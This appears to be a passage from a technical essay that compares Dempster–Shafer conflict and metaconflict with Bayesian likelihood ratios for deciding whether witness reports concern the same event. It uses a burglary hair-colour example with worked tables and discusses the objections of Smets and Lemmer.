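The ratios also depend on what "unreliable" means. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models of testimony. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source makes statements that have no connection with the truth. In a model by Olsson and Staffan Angere, a source can also be "anti-reliable", so that its statements are evidence for the opposite. If the unreliable witnesses in the grouping model always name a wrong colour, the ratios for reliabilities of 0.8 hardly change with ten colours, at 6.44 for agreement and 0.40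 for disagreement. With only two colours, the ratio for agreement falls from 1.64 to 1.36 and the ratio for disagreement rises from 0.36 to 0.64, because two unreliable witnesses will then name the same wrong colour.

Collins and colleagues also found in experiments that people revise their trust in a source based on how expected its claim is. This is often sensible. If red hair has a probability of 0.02 and unreliable witnesses choose evenly among ten colours, one report of "red" lowers a witness's reliability from 0.8 to 0.44. A second independent report of "red" about the same burglar raises it to 0.95.

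### Comparing k with the conflict between unrelated reports

The two-colour case also shows how to interpret the conflict between identical reports. Suppose each source starts with equal odds for the n colours and reports a probability for each. The product of the sources' probabilities for a colour, summed over all the colours, is then 1 − k, and the likelihood ratio for the same event is

n(1 − k).

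Two reports that each give brown 0.8 and red 0.2 have a conflict k of 0.32. With two colours, the ratio is 2 × (1 − 0.32) = 1.36, so the reports are mild evidence for the same burglar. If the second report instead gives red 0.8 and brown 0.2, k is 0.68 and the ratio is 0.64, which favours different burglars.

A conflict of 0 is therefore the wrong baseline for such sources. If the reported probabilities are accurate, reports about unrelated events have an average conflict of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 with two colours and 0.9 with ten. Only a higher conflict is evidence that the reports concern different events.

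The same calculation works for larger collections. A group of m reports with conflict c contributes a factor of nᵐ⁻¹(1 − c). For N reports in r groups, the likelihood of the grouping, compared with a separate event for every report, is

nᴺ⁻ʳ(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cᵣ).

Each additional group reduces the probability by a factor of n, because each new burglar must have a hair colour that fits the reports. The metaconflict does not include this factor.

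Suppose six witnesses with reliabilities of 0.8 all say "brown", and there are ten colours. Each report then gives brown a probability of 0.82 and every other colour 0.02. The product of the factors 1 − cᵢ is about 0.304 whether the reports form one group or two groups of three. The statements are therefore ten times as likely if there was one burglar as they are if three witnesses saw each of two burglars. With simple support functions, the conflict would be 0 either way.

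### The four burglary reports again

In the longer burglary example, the event parts leave far fewer groupings to consider. Report 1 specifies number One and report 3 specifies number Two, so if there were two burglaries, these reports belong in different groups. The anonymous reports 2 and 4 could each concern either shop, which leaves four possible divisions. If the investigator has no reason to favour any of them, each gets a quarter of the 0.4 prior on two burglaries, or 0.1.

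Each posterior probability in the table is the prior multiplied by the probability that no two reliable witnesses in the same group contradict each other, divided by 0.298, the total of these products.

| Grouping | Prior | Probability of no contradiction | Posterior probability | Plausibility (1 − Mcf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 0.194 | 0.390 | 0.116 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.580 | 0.195 | 0.232 |
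| 1 and 2, 3, 4 | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.164 | 0.196 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.103 | 0.123 |

As in the earlier calculation with seven divisions, two burglaries are more probable than one (0.61 in total, against 0.39), but the most probable single grouping puts all four reports together. It is twice as probable as the grouping with the lowest metaconflict.

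The three tests therefore require different prior probabilities of a second burglary. Minimizing the metaconflict gives two groups at any prior above 0.25. Two burglaries become more probable than one above 0.30. The grouping that pairs report 1 with 4 and report 2 with 3 becomes the most probable single grouping only above 0.57.

These posteriors still do not account for agreement between reports. If half of all burglars have brown hair and unreliable witnesses make each statement as often as it is true, counting agreement raises the probability of a single group from 0.390 to 0.405 and that of the lowest-metaconflict grouping from 0.195 to 0.203. The effect is small because report 4, which says only that the burglar had brown hair, shares a group with report 1 or report 2 in four of the five groupings.

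An investigator who wants to know about the burglar at number One does not have to choose a grouping at all. The belief that he was a brown-haired outsider is 0.495 if all the reports belong together, 0.8 if report 1 is alone or with report 4, and 0.545 if report 2 is also in its group. Weighting these by the posteriors gives

0.390 × 0.495 + 0.359 × 0.8 + 0.251 × 0.545 = 0.617.

This value lies between the 0.8 from the best grouping alone and the 0.530 that Schubert obtained by discounting. It reflects the uncertainty about the grouping without weakening report 1 twice for the same doubt.

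The posteriors also give the probability that any two reports concern the same burglary, which is 0.73 for reports 1 and 4 but only 0.39 for reports 1 and 3. An analyst may find these probabilities more useful than a single grouping because they show which parts of the grouping are uncertain.

### The reply that nobody has the necessary priors

A defender of belief functions can object that investigators rarely have the information these calculations need: the number and frequency of hair colours, a model of how witnesses make mistakes and a prior over groupings. Smets argues that belief functions are useful precisely when some of the data for a probability analysis are missing. In Smets's view, probability gives excellent results when its assumptions are close to reality, but its performance deteriorates faster when they are not. Smets also notes that conflict is already part of belief function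 theory, while other measures of discrepancy between sources, such as cross-entropy, need extra assumptions.

Smets offers some experimental support for robustness, from a test in which a belief-function classifier and a standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, sorted artificial cases into three classes. When the data met the statistical method's assumptions, both classified 69% of the cases correctly. When the data violated them, the belief-function classifier was right in 73% of cases and the statistical method in 51%. This is a good reason to take robustness seriously, but the test did not involve deciding how many events there were. Smets knew of no comparison between conflict and the alternatives for that task.

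Lemmer points out that, when masses describe frequencies, estimating them is no different in principle from estimating a Bayesian prior. A witness's strength of 0.8 has to come from a track record or somebody's judgement, just as the frequency of red hair does. Records of hair colour are probably easier to find than records of an anonymous witness's past accuracy.

Both approaches have difficulty when reliability is unknown. Bovens and Hartmann treat all possible values as equally likely and average over them. If r₁ and r₂ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of r₁r₂ is 0.25. With ten colours, the ratio is then 0.75 for disagreement and 3.25 for agreement. The even distribution is an assumption, but the result shows that agreement can be informative even when the investigator knows very little about the witnesses.

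The best way to test the reply is to vary the assumptions. The next table again uses reliabilities of 0.8 and ten colours.

| Assumption | Ratio, both say "brown" | Ratio, "brown" and "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.76 | 0.36 |
| The second witness copies the first with probability 0.2 | 2.65 | 0.36 |
| Unreliable witnesses always say "brown" | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Two burglars have the same colour half the time | 1.90 | 0.50 |
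| Two burglars always have the same colour | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict alone | 1 | 0.36 |

Even a small chance that one witness copied the other makes agreement between their reports much weaker evidence that the reports concern the same event. It doesn't weaken disagreement as evidence that they concern different events, because copies never disagree. An investigator who can't rule out copying is therefore right to give agreement less weight.

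The other rows do not support using conflict alone. If a yellow street lamp makes every unreliable witness say "brown", or if burglars often look alike, both agreement and disagreement become weaker evidence. Using conflict alone means taking the most cautious value in the table for agreement and the least cautious for disagreement. This always favours more events, so it is not neutral about the missing information.

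Treating agreement and disagreement with the same caution would give a range for each. If the investigator knows only that the truth lies somewhere between the original model and burglars who always look alike, the ratio is between 1 and 6.76 for agreement and between 0.36 and 1 for disagreement. Starting from even odds, the probability of different burglars is then between 0.13 and 0.5 if the witnesses agree, and between 0.5 and 0.74 if they disagree. The police could narrow both ranges by checking how often different burglars in solved cases had the same hair colour.
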